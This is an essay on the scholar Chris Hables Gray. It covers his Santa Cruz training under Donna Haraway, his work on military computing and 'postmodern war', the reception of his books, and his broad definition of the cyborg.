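# Chris Hables Gray: career, books and the study of military computing and cyborgs

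## Education, teaching posts and Donna Haraway's influence

Chris Hables Gray (born 1953) is an American scholar who studies the effects of computers on war and of machines on people. Gray's best-known books are *The Cyborg Handbook* (1995), a 540-page collection that Gray edited, *Postmodern War* (1997) and *Cyborg Citizen* (2001). A cyborg, short for "cybernetic organism", is a system that joins living and artificial parts. Gray uses the word broadly, to include both a patient with a pacemaker and a soldier wired into a weapon. People who work on technology and politics read Gray mostly for connecting military computing with everyday medicine and asking what say citizens have in either.

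Gray earned a BA from Stanford University in 1975, in an interdepartmental major called "Human Values and Social Change", and a doctorate in History of Consciousness from the University of California, Santa Cruz (UCSC) in 1991. Both dates and the main title of his dissertation, "Computers as Weapons and Metaphors", come from the Lifeboat Foundation's undated profile, *Professor Chris Hables Gray*. The dissertation's subtitle refers to the American armed forces from 1940 to 1990 and to "postmodern war", Gray's term for war since the Second World War. UCSC's *History of Consciousness Ph.D. Program Alumni* dates his graduation to spring 1991.

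Gray's degrees came sixteen years apart, in 1975 and 1991. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Crown College Core Course Faculty*, a set of staff biographies from about 2024, he taught courses on anarchism and on men and feminism at Stanford in the 1970s, and after school spent "several decades as a working class activist". The gap between the degrees is too short for that, so either the activism continued alongside his academic career or the phrase is loose.

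### History of Consciousness in the 1980s

History of Consciousness, usually shortened to HistCon, is an interdisciplinary graduate program that trains only doctoral students. Much of the following account of its early years comes from *Edges and Ecotones* (Haraway and Reti, 2007), an oral history for which Irene Reti of the UCSC library interviewed Donna Haraway in 2006. Haraway was a participant recalling events about 25 years later, and she says openly that she took sides.

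In the 1970s, as Haraway tells it, students largely ran the program. They formed "praxis groups", including a feminist one, a Marxist one and one on prisons, and had the main say in admissions. Well-known thinkers such as Norman O. Brown and Gregory Bateson had ties to the program. But the professors who looked after its students held their appointments in other departments, and a student who needed help might not get any. Haraway remembers both great work and "trash" from those years. By the late 1970s the university had to close the program or fix it, and it hired the historian Hayden White to fix it. White hired James Clifford. Urged on by the dean, Helene Moglen, the two then hired Haraway, who began teaching in the fall of 1980.

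Haraway's job at Santa Cruz was in feminist theory, and she believes that no American department had hired for such a post before. She was an unusual candidate, having studied zoology and then taken a Yale doctorate that crossed biology, philosophy and the history of science. Johns Hopkins University, where she was teaching, turned down her promotion in the same month that Santa Cruz hired her. She says both decisions were due to her work, which a Hopkins committee did not recognize as history of science.

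Haraway brought to Santa Cruz a trained biologist's knowledge of science and a political question about it. She describes that question as what counted as nature, "and to whom, and at what cost". She also thought interdisciplinary work required more than combining a sociologist's results with a philosopher's. She expected a student with a question about the mind and the body to read Descartes and ask people who knew the subject, rather than rely on a summary.

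Haraway credits the graduate seminars with shaping what she wrote at Santa Cruz, including the essay on cyborgs. At her first one, Gloria Watkins, who writes as bell hooks, held up the syllabus and called it racist. Chela Sandoval told Watkins, in stronger words, that she was wrong, and the group rewrote the syllabus. Haraway also recalls that for many years the program deliberately admitted people whom other universities would probably have refused, if their projects interested the faculty. Gray, an activist who wanted to write about the Pentagon's computers, sounds like that kind of applicant, though this is a guess.

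### The cyborg essay

Manfred Clynes, a scientist and engineer, and Nathan Kline, a psychiatrist, coined the word "cyborg" before Haraway used it, in a 1960 article on space travel called "Cyborgs and Space". They proposed adapting the astronaut to space, while others planned to take an Earth-like environment along. Devices and drugs would regulate the body automatically, leaving the traveller free to explore. The Czech reviewer Miloš Dokulil observed in *The cyborg handbook* (Dokulil, 1996) that the term then languished for decades, more or less confined to science fiction.

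*A Cyborg Manifesto* (Haraway, 1985) revived the idea of the cyborg. The essay first appeared as a "Manifesto for Cyborgs", but most people now read the 1991 version, which Haraway prepared for her book *Simians, Cyborgs and Women*. She calls it an attempt at "an ironic political myth faithful to feminism, socialism, and materialism", and compares this faithfulness to that of a blasphemer, who takes the religion seriously but refuses to worship. Her cyborg is both a fact about how people live with machines and a figure for thinking about politics.

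The argument starts from three boundaries that, in her view, had broken down by the late twentieth century.

- Between humans and animals. Biologists had found no convincing line in language, tool use or social behaviour, and many people no longer felt the need for one.
- Between organisms and machines. Older machines did not move or direct themselves, and anyone could tell them from living things. Newer ones blur the difference between what develops by itself and what somebody designs.
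- Between the physical and the non-physical. Haraway treats this as a special case of the organism-machine boundary. Microelectronic devices are tiny, are everywhere and work by signals, which makes them hard to see, and she thinks their politics are as hard to see as their parts.

If those lines do not hold, politics cannot rest on a pure human nature or on women's special closeness to nature. This argument was aimed at other feminists of the time, some of whom saw technology as a male project and looked for an alternative in the natural and the organic.

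Haraway acknowledges that the cyborg's origins are a difficulty, calling cyborgs the illegitimate children of militarism and patriarchal capitalism. She points to C3I, the military's abbreviation for command, control, communication and intelligence, which she says accounted for $84 billion of the 1984 American defence budget. In a table of old and new terms, she contrasts the Second World War with "Star Wars", the nickname of President Reagan's missile-defence plan, and the mind with artificial intelligence. From one perspective, a cyborg world is the last stage of control over the planet, carried out in the name of defence.

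Haraway answers concerns about the cyborg's military ancestry by saying that illegitimate children are often disloyal to their fathers. Alone, this argument is weak, because it shows that ancestry does not settle what the cyborg can be used for but gives nobody a reason to want one. She offers a better reason in her account of disputes within feminism. Women of colour had objected that the "woman" in whose name feminists spoke was usually white, and Haraway draws on Sandoval, who described a political identity that people build through coalition rather than a shared essence. The cyborg has no natural unity or innocent origin to return to, so it suits people who must form alliances out of partial and conflicting identities, and who already work in the electronics economy whether they like it or not. Haraway wants her readers to consider both the control and the possible kinship with animals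 and machines, because people can see things from each perspective that they cannot see from the other.

A metaphor may not have that much political effect, but a student of military computing could take a definite research question from the essay: if the armed forces helped to make the cyborg, how did they do it?

### How much of this reached Gray

The usual account is that Haraway directed Gray's dissertation. Spinuzzi (2010), in *Reading :: Postmodern War*, a review on a personal blog, says Gray's book grew out of a dissertation "apparently" directed by her, but gives no source.

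UCSC's own pages do not establish who Gray's adviser was. His entry in the alumni list gives a graduation date, a job and four books, but no adviser. The omission means little, because very few entries name one. Jennifer Terry, who graduated a few months after Gray, lists Haraway and Barbara Epstein, and Caren Kaplan lists Clifford. When Haraway discusses the early feminist theory seminars with Reti, she recalls Watkins, Sandoval, Kaplan, Katie King and Gloria Anzaldúa, among others. Gray is not in that group, but it dates from the first years after 1980, and he finished in 1991.

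The circumstances support Spinuzzi's guess. HistCon had a small faculty, Haraway was its specialist in science and technology, and Gray was writing about computers, so she was probably on his committee and may well have chaired it. The dissertation's front matter, where a committee is normally listed, could confirm this, but until someone cites it, "apparently" is the right word. Gray very likely sat in Haraway's seminars too, but that is also an inference, based on the size of the program.

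Gray's ideas overlap with Haraway's. Gray's title treats computers as both weapons and metaphors, and Haraway often treats a thing as both a real object and a figure of speech. She told Reti that she had always been interested in "metaphors that are also real places", and the cyborg, her central figure, is one of her examples. Gray went on to use that figure for decades, and the Lifeboat Foundation profile includes a video in which Gray discusses the "Manifesto for Cyborgs".

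Gray could also have picked up an interest in military machines from people at Santa Cruz other than Haraway. Paul Edwards, who graduated from HistCon in 1988, was working on computers and Cold War politics, and later published *The Closed World* on the subject. In *Cyberpunks in Cyberspace*, Edwards argues that military needs steered American computer research and that the resulting machines strengthened a view of the world as a closed system under American control. For the second claim he cites his own forthcoming book and "Gray 1991", which matches the year of Gray's dissertation. Sharon Ghamari-Tabrizi, a 1993 graduate, wrote on the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. This small circle shared a subject, and part of what is called Haraway's influence may be what its members taught one another.

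Haraway worked with Gray after his degree, writing the opening piece of *The Cyborg Handbook* in 1995. Gray also reprinted "Cyborgs and Space" there, along with an interview with Clynes, and included an essay by Ron Eglash, another HistCon graduate. Dokulil, reviewing the collection, described Haraway as one of the main initiators of "cyborgology", the study of cyborgs. The *Handbook* is good evidence that she and Gray had a working relationship in 1995, but poor evidence about who signed what in 1991, since an editor might invite such a piece from any leading author, not only a former supervisor.

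### Posts since 1991

After the doctorate, Gray held fellowships and visiting posts and worked at small colleges, though the biographical notes give few dates. The fullest early account is *Chris Hables Gray*, an undated author note at the bookseller Alibris, written while Gray was working in Montana. It lists lecturing at UCSC and three fellowships after 1991: at Oregon State University's Center for the Humanities, with NASA's history program, and, as an Eisenhower Fellow, at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic. In the same period, Gray was also a guest professor at Oregon State and Masaryk and spent two years with Goddard College.

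Only the NASA fellowship has a firm date. Gray was a "1994-95 NASA Fellow in Aerospace History", according to a *Library Journal* review of the *Handbook* reprinted on AbeBooks, so the book came out during the fellowship or just after it. The order of his other posts is uncertain because the Alibris note lists fellowships and teaching separately.

The Montana job was at the University of Great Falls, where Gray was associate professor of Cultural Studies of Science and Technology and of Computer Science. *Chris Gray*, a speaker's page from Barcelona's centre for contemporary culture (CCCB), gives only the cultural studies part of the title. It also lists Gray's book *Postmodern War* (1997), which places Gray at Great Falls in 1997 or later.

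After that, Gray's posts overlap. The Lifeboat Foundation profile lists Gray as professor and core faculty in interdisciplinary studies at the Union Institute and University, while also lecturing at California State University Monterey Bay and at Crown College, an undergraduate college of UC Santa Cruz. The profile mentions a 2021 book, but its list of jobs may be older. Singularity Weblog described Gray in 2013 as lecturing at UC Santa Cruz and Monterey Bay, which dates those two posts but not the one at the Union Institute. The UC Santa Cruz biography lists Goddard, the Union Institute and Great Falls as full-time positions, and adds teaching at University College Cork in Ireland and, "most recently", at New York University.

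Gray's longest-running connection is with Crown College at UC Santa Cruz, where Gray taught the required core course on ethics and technology "for many years". The university's *Crown Faculty Fellows* lists Gray as a lecturer with interests in activism and California history. An author page at Middle Tennessee State University gives the rank as "continuing lecturer", a more secure grade that the University of California awards after several years of service and a review.

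On 20 August 2024 the website of the Society for Social Studies of Science (4S) published a summary of an article, Gray (2024), in *Gaza and AI*, with the byline "Chris Gray, Stanford University, US". But the UCSC biography from about the same date mentions Stanford only for the BA and the teaching in the 1970s. Six months later, 4S's *Book Announcement* (2025) gave no affiliation and described Gray as based in California (it uses "they" for Gray, where most other notes use "he"). The Stanford byline looks like a mistake, perhaps a mix-up with the undergraduate degree, though a short visiting arrangement is possible.

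Gray teaches at UC Santa Cruz, according to the author note in Gray (2025), *AI, sacred violence, and war*, the most recent dated source for Gray's post. The UC Santa Cruz alumni list has Gray as a lecturer at Crown College. The list includes people who graduated as late as summer 2025, but the newest book it gives for Gray is from 2005, so the job title may be just as old.

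## From the dissertation to "Postmodern War"

Gray has talked about how the interest in military computing began, but the explanation does not seem to be in print. Danaylov (2013), in *Chris Hables Gray on AI and the Singularity*, lists it among the topics of a recorded interview but does not summarize what Gray said. Judging by the passages Spinuzzi quotes, the preface to *Postmodern War* is about history rather than about Gray. In it, Gray rejects a "dogma" among historians that history does not progress, and adds that "love and cancer both progress, grow, and spread". Gray's activism is a plausible source of the interest, but nobody has documented that link.

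In 1987 Gray gave two conference papers on military artificial intelligence (AI), and in 1988 published a review of the Strategic Computing Program, a $600 million Pentagon AI effort begun in 1983. The American military had paid for most AI research since about 1960, but *Computing, research, and war* (1989) describes how it tied the money to particular products only in the 1980s. The Strategic Computing Program had three of these products. Gray treated the program as a small part of what the armed forces were doing with AI, and asked how the work would affect universities, policy and people's idea of what a human being is. The review cites Haraway's cyborg essay, three years before Gray finished the doctorate. Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s* quotes a 1988 paper in which Gray called the software for running the Star Wars missile shield "probably the most complex and the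 largest software project ever".

Others were also studying military computing. In 1981, computer scientists who feared a nuclear war formed Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR). According to Finn and DuPont, its early members read military planning documents and pointed out what computers could not do in battle. Gray wrote a paper on Aegis, the US Navy's computerized air-defence system, for the group's 1990 conference. In 1988, an Aegis cruiser, the USS Vincennes, had shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 civilians.

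Gray returned to the Vincennes case in *War and Information Technology*, around the time of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *War and Information Technology* argues that a weapon can only be judged together with its crew, their training, the doctrine they follow and the politics of the mission. The Vincennes crew had trained to fight the Soviet fleet, and its combat information centre had a badly designed interface. Other American ships had identified the airliner correctly, but the Vincennes was in charge because it had the best computers. Gray says a system has still failed when the people running it make the error.

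James Nugent, in a reply that CPSR published on the same page, says that Gray does not understand how ships defend themselves. Gray had blamed a jammed gun and unreliable short-range guns, among other things. Nugent answers that a captain fires long-range missiles first whether or not the guns work, and that Gray had ruled out the jammed gun as a cause in his 1990 paper. He also says that Aegis tracked the aircraft properly and never made the decision to fire. Nugent is convincing about the guns, but he agrees with Gray about the faults in the interface and the training, and those two faults are enough to support Gray's general rule.

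### A weapon and a metaphor

Gray's 1991 dissertation, "Computers as Weapons and Metaphors", covers computers used as weapons, for example to guide missiles or sort radar signals for gunners. It also covers the computer as a metaphor, which leads people to picture a battle as a flow of data or a soldier as one component of a system. The metaphor matters to Gray because officers who picture war this way will buy equipment and write doctrine to match. One example is the military slogan that information is the most important "force multiplier", meaning something that makes the same number of troops more effective.

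Paul Edwards, also a HistCon graduate, took much the same double view. In *Cyberpunks in Cyberspace* he argues that we can't understand computers as tools without also seeing them as "cultural metaphors", and he cites Haraway's essay for his account of both imagination and cyborgs. His main example is Igloo White, an operation in the Vietnam War. From 1967 to 1972 the US Air Force spread thousands of sensors, shaped like twigs and animal droppings, along the Ho Chi Minh Trail in Laos. When a sensor picked up an engine or body heat, computers in Thailand plotted the target as a white "worm" on a map and guided jets to the right square, and they could also release the bombs.

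Igloo White cost nearly $1 billion a year. The Air Force said it had destroyed over 35,000 trucks, but a 1971 Senate report noted that the previous year's claims alone far exceeded the number of trucks the American embassy believed North Vietnam had. The communists still managed a major tank offensive in the south in 1972. The system did much less as a weapon than the Air Force said, but its seemingly complete picture of a war under control was persuasive enough to keep it running for five years.

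Edwards uses this kind of evidence to explain Cold War America, specifically its closed-world view of the globe and how the likeness between computers and minds changed the way people thought about themselves. Gray uses it to explain war as an institution over about five centuries, and he wants to help end war.

Edwards cites Gray's dissertation, and Gray's 1997 book includes Edwards's term "high-technology war" in a long list of rival names for postmodern war. The list credits "hypermodern war" to a 1991 personal communication from Haraway. So Haraway and Gray were discussing the subject in the year of Gray's doctorate, although this does not show that she supervised it.

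### Science fiction as evidence

In *There Will Be War!*, an article in *Science Fiction Studies*, Gray (1994) looked for the military's metaphors in American science fiction. The article covers a boom in future-war books after 1980, which included more than 30 volumes of anthologies. Gray found three ideas in both the pro-war stories and Pentagon planning: information multiplies force, new technology decides battles, and soldiers must merge with their machines. Older writers had often imagined a superweapon that would end war, but the newer ones mostly took war to be a permanent part of human nature.

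Gray also wrote to the authors to ask whom they had worked with. In 1985 the Air Force held a conference at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio to plan for future war, and eight science fiction writers attended. One of them, Susan Shwartz, objected to an experiment in which researchers had put a computer chip in a dog's brain as a step towards doing the same to pilots. She later wrote a story about cloned soldiers linked by computer. Another, James Gunn, recalled that the writers were a humanizing influence and steered the talk towards preventing wars.

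The article centers on Jerry Pournelle, who did not attend the conference. Before editing the anthology series *There Will Be War*, Pournelle had worked for aerospace companies and edited a top-secret study of missile strategy. He then campaigned with other writers for the Star Wars missile defense program, and President Reagan supplied a cover blurb for one of his books on it.

This is good evidence that soldiers and some novelists knew each other and thought alike, but weaker evidence that the fiction changed policy. Gray's best case is the physicist Leo Szilard, who had read H. G. Wells's novel about atomic war by 1932 and within a few years worked out how a chain reaction could make a bomb. The modern cases are less clear. Dan Quayle cited a Tom Clancy thriller in 1988 to support anti-satellite missiles, but he could have wanted the missiles before he came across the novel. Gray does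 not claim that stories alone produce weapons. He calls contemporary war "obscenely over-determined", meaning that it has more causes than it needs.

Gray sometimes accepts a good story on limited evidence. The novelist Robert Heinlein remembered recruiting fellow writers during the Second World War to study defences against kamikaze attacks. L. Sprague de Camp, one of those he named, told Gray that he had instead tested hydraulic valves and windshield de-icers. Gray searched the naval records and found that reports on the attacks did pass through the right base in Philadelphia. He accepted Heinlein's basic claim, although no document he cites places Heinlein on the project.

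The article ends by suggesting that people who are sure war will come tend to bring it about. Gray answers the claim that war is natural by pointing out that most people never fight in one. But Gray also concedes in a note that it takes only one aggressor to have a war, which is a problem for anyone hoping to end war by imagining peace, because the aggressor has to imagine it too.

### The argument of *Postmodern War*

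*Postmodern War* (1997) has thirteen chapters in three parts, on the present, the past and the future. The book's central definition appears almost word for word in a note to the 1994 article, where Gray refers readers to his 1991 dissertation for a longer discussion. The main idea therefore goes back to the dissertation.

Military historians usually date modern war from the 1500s to the middle or late twentieth century. In *Postmodern War*, Gray describes how it ended. Modern states had been working towards total war, in which they would use everything they had against an enemy's whole society. They achieved this in the Second World War, with the death camps and the destruction of cities from Warsaw to Hiroshima. But the science that made total war possible kept improving the weapons, and total war between great powers soon became what Gray calls "suicidal", because it would have killed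 both sides.

War continued because states found other ways to fight. The nuclear powers competed through proxies, small wars, politics and trade, while smaller countries and armed movements fought wars that the great powers often did not want. The arms race also went on. According to Gray, postmodern war depends on enough international tension to keep weapons development at its peak and enough fear to keep the major powers from using those weapons on each other. The United States has never fully demobilized since 1945, and Gray finds war in its economy, elections and television ratings.

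A believer in nuclear deterrence could accept all of this and call it a success, since the major powers have not fought each other directly on anything like the old scale. Gray replies that the arrangement is unstable and that nobody controls it. "War cannot be managed", he insists in the book. The two sides disagree about how long the major powers can keep avoiding such a war, and a history of war cannot settle that.

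An army that cannot use its full force needs some other advantage, and computers seem to offer one by providing the information to find the right target, hit only that, and bring the soldiers home. Gray thinks this hope rests on an illusion, going back to the 1500s, that war can be a science. Gray calls the irrational faith that new technology will bring victory "technophilia."

Gray acknowledges that the machines sometimes work. The first chapter opens with the 1995 peace talks on Bosnia, held at Wright-Patterson, where American officials showed the Balkan presidents a three-dimensional computer map of the disputed land. The French pointed out that the map had no data on which ethnic groups lived where, but Gray says it still helped to produce an agreement. Gray then describes two possible futures, one in which simulation replaces fighting and one that ends in genocide.

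### Kuwait, 1991

Gray's second chapter is about the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait. *Business Week* said the conflict marked a shift from one form of war to another, for three reasons: high-technology systems worked together, computers and communications were everywhere, and public relations helped to achieve military aims. Gray replies that this was "not all that different from Vietnam". Igloo White supports his point, since it also had linked sensors and aircraft, computers, and dazzled reporters visiting the control room.

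Smart weapons got better publicity in the 1991 Gulf War. General Norman Schwarzkopf played videotapes of laser-guided bombs destroying buildings in Baghdad, and viewers around the world, as Edwards puts it, "rode the eye of the bomb". In the later statement for CPSR, Gray credits the victory instead to massed bombing by B-52s, an aircraft from the 1950s, which broke the main Iraqi army. He says the smart weapons were much less accurate than the military claimed, and that the Patriot missiles, fired to stop Iraqi rockets, "hit nothing".

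Gray adds that the destruction of Iraq's infrastructure led to the deaths of 300,000 women and children. Gray attributes this figure to the United Nations, aid groups and a Harvard study, but cites no document and does not separate the effects of the bombing from those of the trade sanctions on Iraq.

Kuwait is also an awkward case for the book. Gray describes postmodern battles as "confusing, distant, and squalid", and denies that they decide anything. The coalition set out to free Kuwait and did it in weeks. Gray could answer that the political result was poor, because Saddam Hussein stayed in power and American troops were back twelve years later. That answer fits the list of features of postmodern war that Gray gives around page 169. Spinuzzi quotes five of them:

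- "The main moral justification for war is now peace." Governments present their wars as ways of stopping or preventing other wars.
- "War is becoming cyborgian." People and machines fight as parts of one system. Spinuzzi's example is the Predator drone, which came into wide use after the book.
- The battlefield has become a three-dimensional "battlespace".
- "Many targets may not be attacked." Even a very strong army has to hold back.
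- "Wars can only be won politically." The United States had more powerful weapons than its enemy in Vietnam, and lost.

### "The Crisis of InfoWar"

A year after the book, Gray applied its argument to InfoWar, the idea, fashionable in the military in the 1990s, that control of information decides wars. In *The Crisis of InfoWar* (1998), an essay for an arts festival, he says that the term hides a crisis in war itself, which is "locked into two key paradoxes".

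*Postmodern War* describes the paradox of total war. From the 1500s to 1945, modern war grew into an industrial and scientific system whose goal was effective total war. Postmodern war emerged when total war became impossible to pursue at its highest level because it would bring a real apocalypse.

The paradox of information is that modern and postmodern war both depend on manipulating information and on its increasing power, "and yet we don't really know what information is". Gray says Claude Shannon's theory deals with redundancy in signals and leaves that question open. He then cites results about the limits of knowledge: Kurt Gödel (whom the essay calls Hans) showed that formal systems are incomplete or contradictory, and Gregory Bateson concluded that a part of a system cannot fully understand the whole.

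The paradox of total war is much the stronger of the two. People used fire long before they knew what it was, and a navy can use radar without a philosophy of information. Gödel's theorem applies to consistent formal systems that can express basic arithmetic, and can't be used to determine whether a general's forecast of tomorrow's enemy movements will be right. Gray also asserts that "encryption always trumps decryption", but Allied codebreakers broke many enemy ciphers in the Second World War.

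The essay is better when Gray turns to history and institutions. After 1945 American planners tried game theory and crisis management for nuclear weapons, then the electronic battlefield in Vietnam, then a doctrine of low-intensity conflict, then AI weapons and Star Wars. Each time they assumed that war was inevitable and that new information technology would win it. InfoWar came next, and Gray adds two practical objections that are still good: information technology changes faster than any army can buy it, and the societies that depend on it most are the easiest to disrupt. The remark that the US military had tried since the 1970s to use AI in battle "with no success" is now out of date, and Gray's own recent work is about an AI system that helps choose targets in Gaza.

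### Reception

An early review in Publishers Weekly, *Postmodern War* (1997), praises Gray's history of planning and management in the American military after the Second World War. The reviewer found the style difficult for anyone without a command of "cyber-age and deconstructionist vocabularies", and thought readers might dismiss the conclusion, that people can undo war by changing how they talk and act, as a new version of "give peace a chance". Mediamatic's notice, *Postmodern War* (1998), is warmer and reads like publisher's copy, but still calls the book "sometimes rambling". Beer's review, *Postmodern War* (1997), appeared in the *American Political Science Review*, which printed the author's name as "Charles Hables Gray".

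The literary critic Fredric Jameson had already called Vietnam a postmodern war in 1984, and Gray credits him. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Postmodern War*, a set of class notes, lists Gray first among theorists including Jean Baudrillard and Paul Virilio, and warns that the term means different things to different people. Of the qualities in the notes, the importance of information and the origin between the Second World War and Vietnam are close to Gray's account, while the "sense of absurdity" is less close.

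Spinuzzi reviewed the book thirteen years after it appeared. He wrote that its rage had made Gray careless, and he was reluctant to take many of its claims at face value. Some of his criticisms are stronger than others.

Spinuzzi says that Gray confuses netwar with network-centric warfare. John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt, analysts at the RAND research institute, coined "netwar" for conflicts between loosely networked groups and their opponents. Network-centric warfare is a plan for linking a regular army's own forces by computer. Gray's first chapter lists netwar and cyberwar as separate labels and credits both to Arquilla and Ronfeldt, so Gray knew that the terms differed. Gray is also unlikely to have confused the names "netwar" and "network-centric warfare", since the latter only became common around 1998. But Gray may still have blurred the two ideas on page 24, where Spinuzzi found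 the problem.

Spinuzzi is probably right about Bruno Latour, the French sociologist of science. He reports that Gray attacks Latour for wanting nonhumans to have the same rights as humans. Latour argued that things act on us and that politics should find a way to represent them, which is a much weaker claim than that machines should have human rights.

The criticism about missiles is only half fair. According to Spinuzzi, Gray scoffed at the threat from Third World countries and treated it as an excuse for larger military budgets. Spinuzzi cites the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold nuclear technology abroad, as a counterexample. But Gray's first chapter warns of the "incredible spread" of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to dozens of states and even to small groups. Gray recognized the proliferation but doubted the Pentagon's use of it to justify larger budgets.

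Gray had faulted AI researchers for failing to learn from the Bhagavad Gita. Spinuzzi objects that the poem tells the warrior Arjuna to kill his enemies for the glory of Shiva, but the god in the poem is Krishna, as the full title of Arnold's well-known translation, *The Song Celestial*, shows. His objection still holds despite this mistake, because the Gita did begin as an argument for going into battle. But in Indian tradition it also became what an essay in The New York Review of Books calls "a bible for pacifism", so Gray was not alone in finding a peaceful lesson in it.

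The general complaint about carelessness is justified. In the first chapter, Gray compares war to Proteus, who he says could change shape as long as he touched the ground, until Hercules lifted him off it. Gray has confused Proteus, who did change shape, with Antaeus, the giant Hercules lifted because he drew his strength from the earth. Mistakes like this don't weaken the argument about total war, but they are a good reason to check the book's details before repeating them.

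Spinuzzi was more impressed by the list of features. He thought it made sense and was consistent with later work on "fourth-generation warfare", a theory of conflicts between states and non-state opponents. He also saw possible common ground with Philip Bobbitt's *The Shield of Achilles*, a history of war and the state that covers much of the same century.

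## The cyborg books, from "The Cyborg Handbook" to "Modified"

Gray applied to HistCon because of Haraway's cyborg essay, but did not plan to write about cyborgs. In *Homo Ciborg* (2011), an essay in Spanish translation, Gray remembers thinking of cyborgs as real enough but still part of the future. While studying the Pentagon, Gray found that the armed forces already had cyborgs, which they called "man-machine" systems or simply weapons, and decided that these were the key feature of postmodern war. Gray then began to see the same joining of people and machines in medicine, work and entertainment.

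Gray also writes in the essay that he did graduate work under Haraway's direction, which confirms Spinuzzi's guess that she was his adviser. UCSC's pages don't list an adviser for him.

After the doctorate, Gray used the fellowship at Oregon State to study how people applied the idea of the cyborg. He had assumed Manfred Clynes, who coined the word, was dead, since nobody in the field had heard from him in years. Gray wrote to Clynes's publishers and learned that Clynes lived in the same small town in northern California as Haraway.

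### *The Cyborg Handbook*

Gray was the lead editor of *The Cyborg Handbook* (1995), working with Heidi Figueroa-Sarriera, a social psychologist, and Steven Mentor, who teaches English. Its forty-odd texts include scholarly essays, science fiction, and facsimile pages from medical reports and from NASA and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. Matthew Fuller notes in his review, *Cyborg Anthropology*, that historians would normally draw on such reports without reprinting them. He approves of printing them because the engineers and critics write in different jargons and often want opposite things. Readers can also check for themselves how much of the cyborg's history is military.

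Haraway's foreword, "Cyborgs and Symbionts", extends the idea of the cyborg beyond individual bodies. Gray later cited it for the phrase "Cyborg Gaia", meaning the whole Earth as one mixture of living things and machines.

One of Gray's own pieces interprets a job advertisement from the McDonnell Aircraft Company, a maker of military planes. Fuller calls it a "dry reading-between-the-lines". A job advertisement suits such a reading because the company has to make weapons work sound attractive to the people it hopes to hire. Fuller thinks the piece shows that a reader can still tell the academics from the military people, even when they share a book.

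Fuller also admired Figueroa-Sarriera's essay on the roboticist Hans Moravec, who imagined copying the mind into a computer and discarding the body. He set it beside a Philip K. Dick story in the same collection, in which a ship's computer tries to keep a neurotic passenger sane through ten years of faulty frozen sleep. Fuller's main complaint was that the collection lacked urgency. Genetic engineering was entering ordinary life with hardly any public debate, and he had no patience for "excruciatingly banal reports" on watching *Star Trek*. He also thought many of the essays still followed an old habit in cultural studies of sorting everything into domination and resistance.

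### Who counts as a cyborg

The *Handbook*'s editors wanted readers to think beyond movie cyborgs. Glavanakova's *Cyborg Body Politics* quotes them as writing, "It's not just Robocop, it is our grandmother with a pacemaker." Their introduction, as quoted in *We Are Borg*, counts anyone with an artificial organ or limb as "technically a cyborg", along with anyone immunized against a disease or taking drugs to think or feel better. Gray later defined a cyborg as any self-regulating system with both living and artificial parts. The system need not include a human, so a cockroach with electrodes in its head qualifies, as does an engineered microbe.

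The grandmother easily meets the definition of a cyborg. Her pacemaker senses her heartbeat and sends a pulse when her heart beats too slowly, so the pacemaker and the heart regulate each other.

A vaccinated person is a harder case. The vaccine exposes the immune system to a weakened virus or a piece of one, the body makes its own antibodies and memory cells, and the vaccine breaks down. Someone who caught measles as a child ends up with much the same protection, yet by Gray's definition only the vaccinated person is a cyborg. Gray counts vaccination because it "reprograms" the immune system, so the artificial part is a designed change and no device has to remain in the body. That is consistent, but it means that one of two nearly identical bodies can be a cyborg and the other not, because of their histories.

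It also makes almost everyone a cyborg. The critic N. Katherine Hayles, whom *We Are Borg* cites, estimated in 1995 that about 10% of Americans were literal cyborgs. She must have been using a stricter test, since most Americans have been vaccinated.

In a 2003 review of Gray's *Cyborg Citizen*, Ian Stoner, then a doctoral student in philosophy, questions how broadly Gray uses the word "cyborg". Stoner accepts that people with hearing aids and contact lenses are cyborgs. But Gray also includes people who drive cars or check email, and at one point a fictional vampire, on the grounds that he lives between categories such as life and death. Stoner asks how cyborgs can be an important feature of the present if everyone who uses a tool is one.

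In *Homo Ciborg*, Gray responds by asking what kind of cyborg you are rather than whether you are one. Gray sorts cyborgs by the living thing involved, the technology (such as a mechanical limb or an altered gene) and how closely the two are joined. In *Cyborgs/Power + Cyborg/Art = Race, Gender, Class*, Gray, Mentor and Olivares (2013) also distinguish formal cyborgs, which meet the technical definition, from "mundane" ones, such as people who are rarely without their phones. A mundane cyborg's link to the machine can come and go. "Mammal" is also a broad category, and biologists find it useful because they divide it into smaller ones. "Cyborg" can be defended in the same way, but most of its usefulness then comes from the smaller categories.

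Writers with practical aims have often preferred to start with a narrower definition. In a keynote to an engineering conference, Clarke (2010) limits the word "cyborg" to humans with a device that restores or extends what they can do. Haddow (2023) writes about the "everyday cyborg", a person living with an implanted defibrillator.

Gray's wide definition of a cyborg still excludes machines with no living part, which are robots. Gray and colleagues insist that the military drones of 2013 were not robots, because people controlled them directly. This correction is useful because someone who hears that a robot killed a family may not think to ask who was operating it.

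They also defend the word because it exposes denial. They compare a person who fits the definition but refuses the label to someone who claims not to be *Homo sapiens*. *Homo Ciborg* invites readers to tell their friends that vaccinations have made them cyborgs, and predicts that most will respond with horror and disgust. According to Gray, NASA sponsored the conference where Clynes introduced the term but never adopted it, preferring "bioinstrumentation" or "human-machine systems". When Danaylov interviewed Gray in 2013, they discussed why NASA and the US military had actively avoided the word.

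Denial is a weak explanation for this. An engineer ordering a heart monitor for a spacesuit needs a term specific enough for the supplier to know what to send, and "cyborg" is too general. Friends who did object might think the definition is too wide. If Gray treats every objection to the word as a symptom of denial, he rules out any good reason for rejecting it.

### Kinds of soldier

War is where Gray's advice to ask "what kind" works best. Gray (2003), in *Posthuman Soldiers in Postmodern War*, an article in the journal *Body & Society*, describes several kinds of military cyborg that have appeared as weapon systems multiplied after 1939:

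- Pilots and tele-operators, who control a machine from inside it or from far away.
- "Info-cyborgs", from political operatives to clerks, including everyone who tends the computers and weapons.
- Soldiers and sailors who do the fighting.

Gray sets these beside a revived type of irregular fighter whom many commentators called "bestial". Gray thinks it is no coincidence that supposedly "prehuman" wars broke out just as military research was bringing "posthumans" closer, meaning people so altered that the word "human" no longer fits. Gray sees both as part of one crisis, in which science has made modern war impossible but has not ended war.

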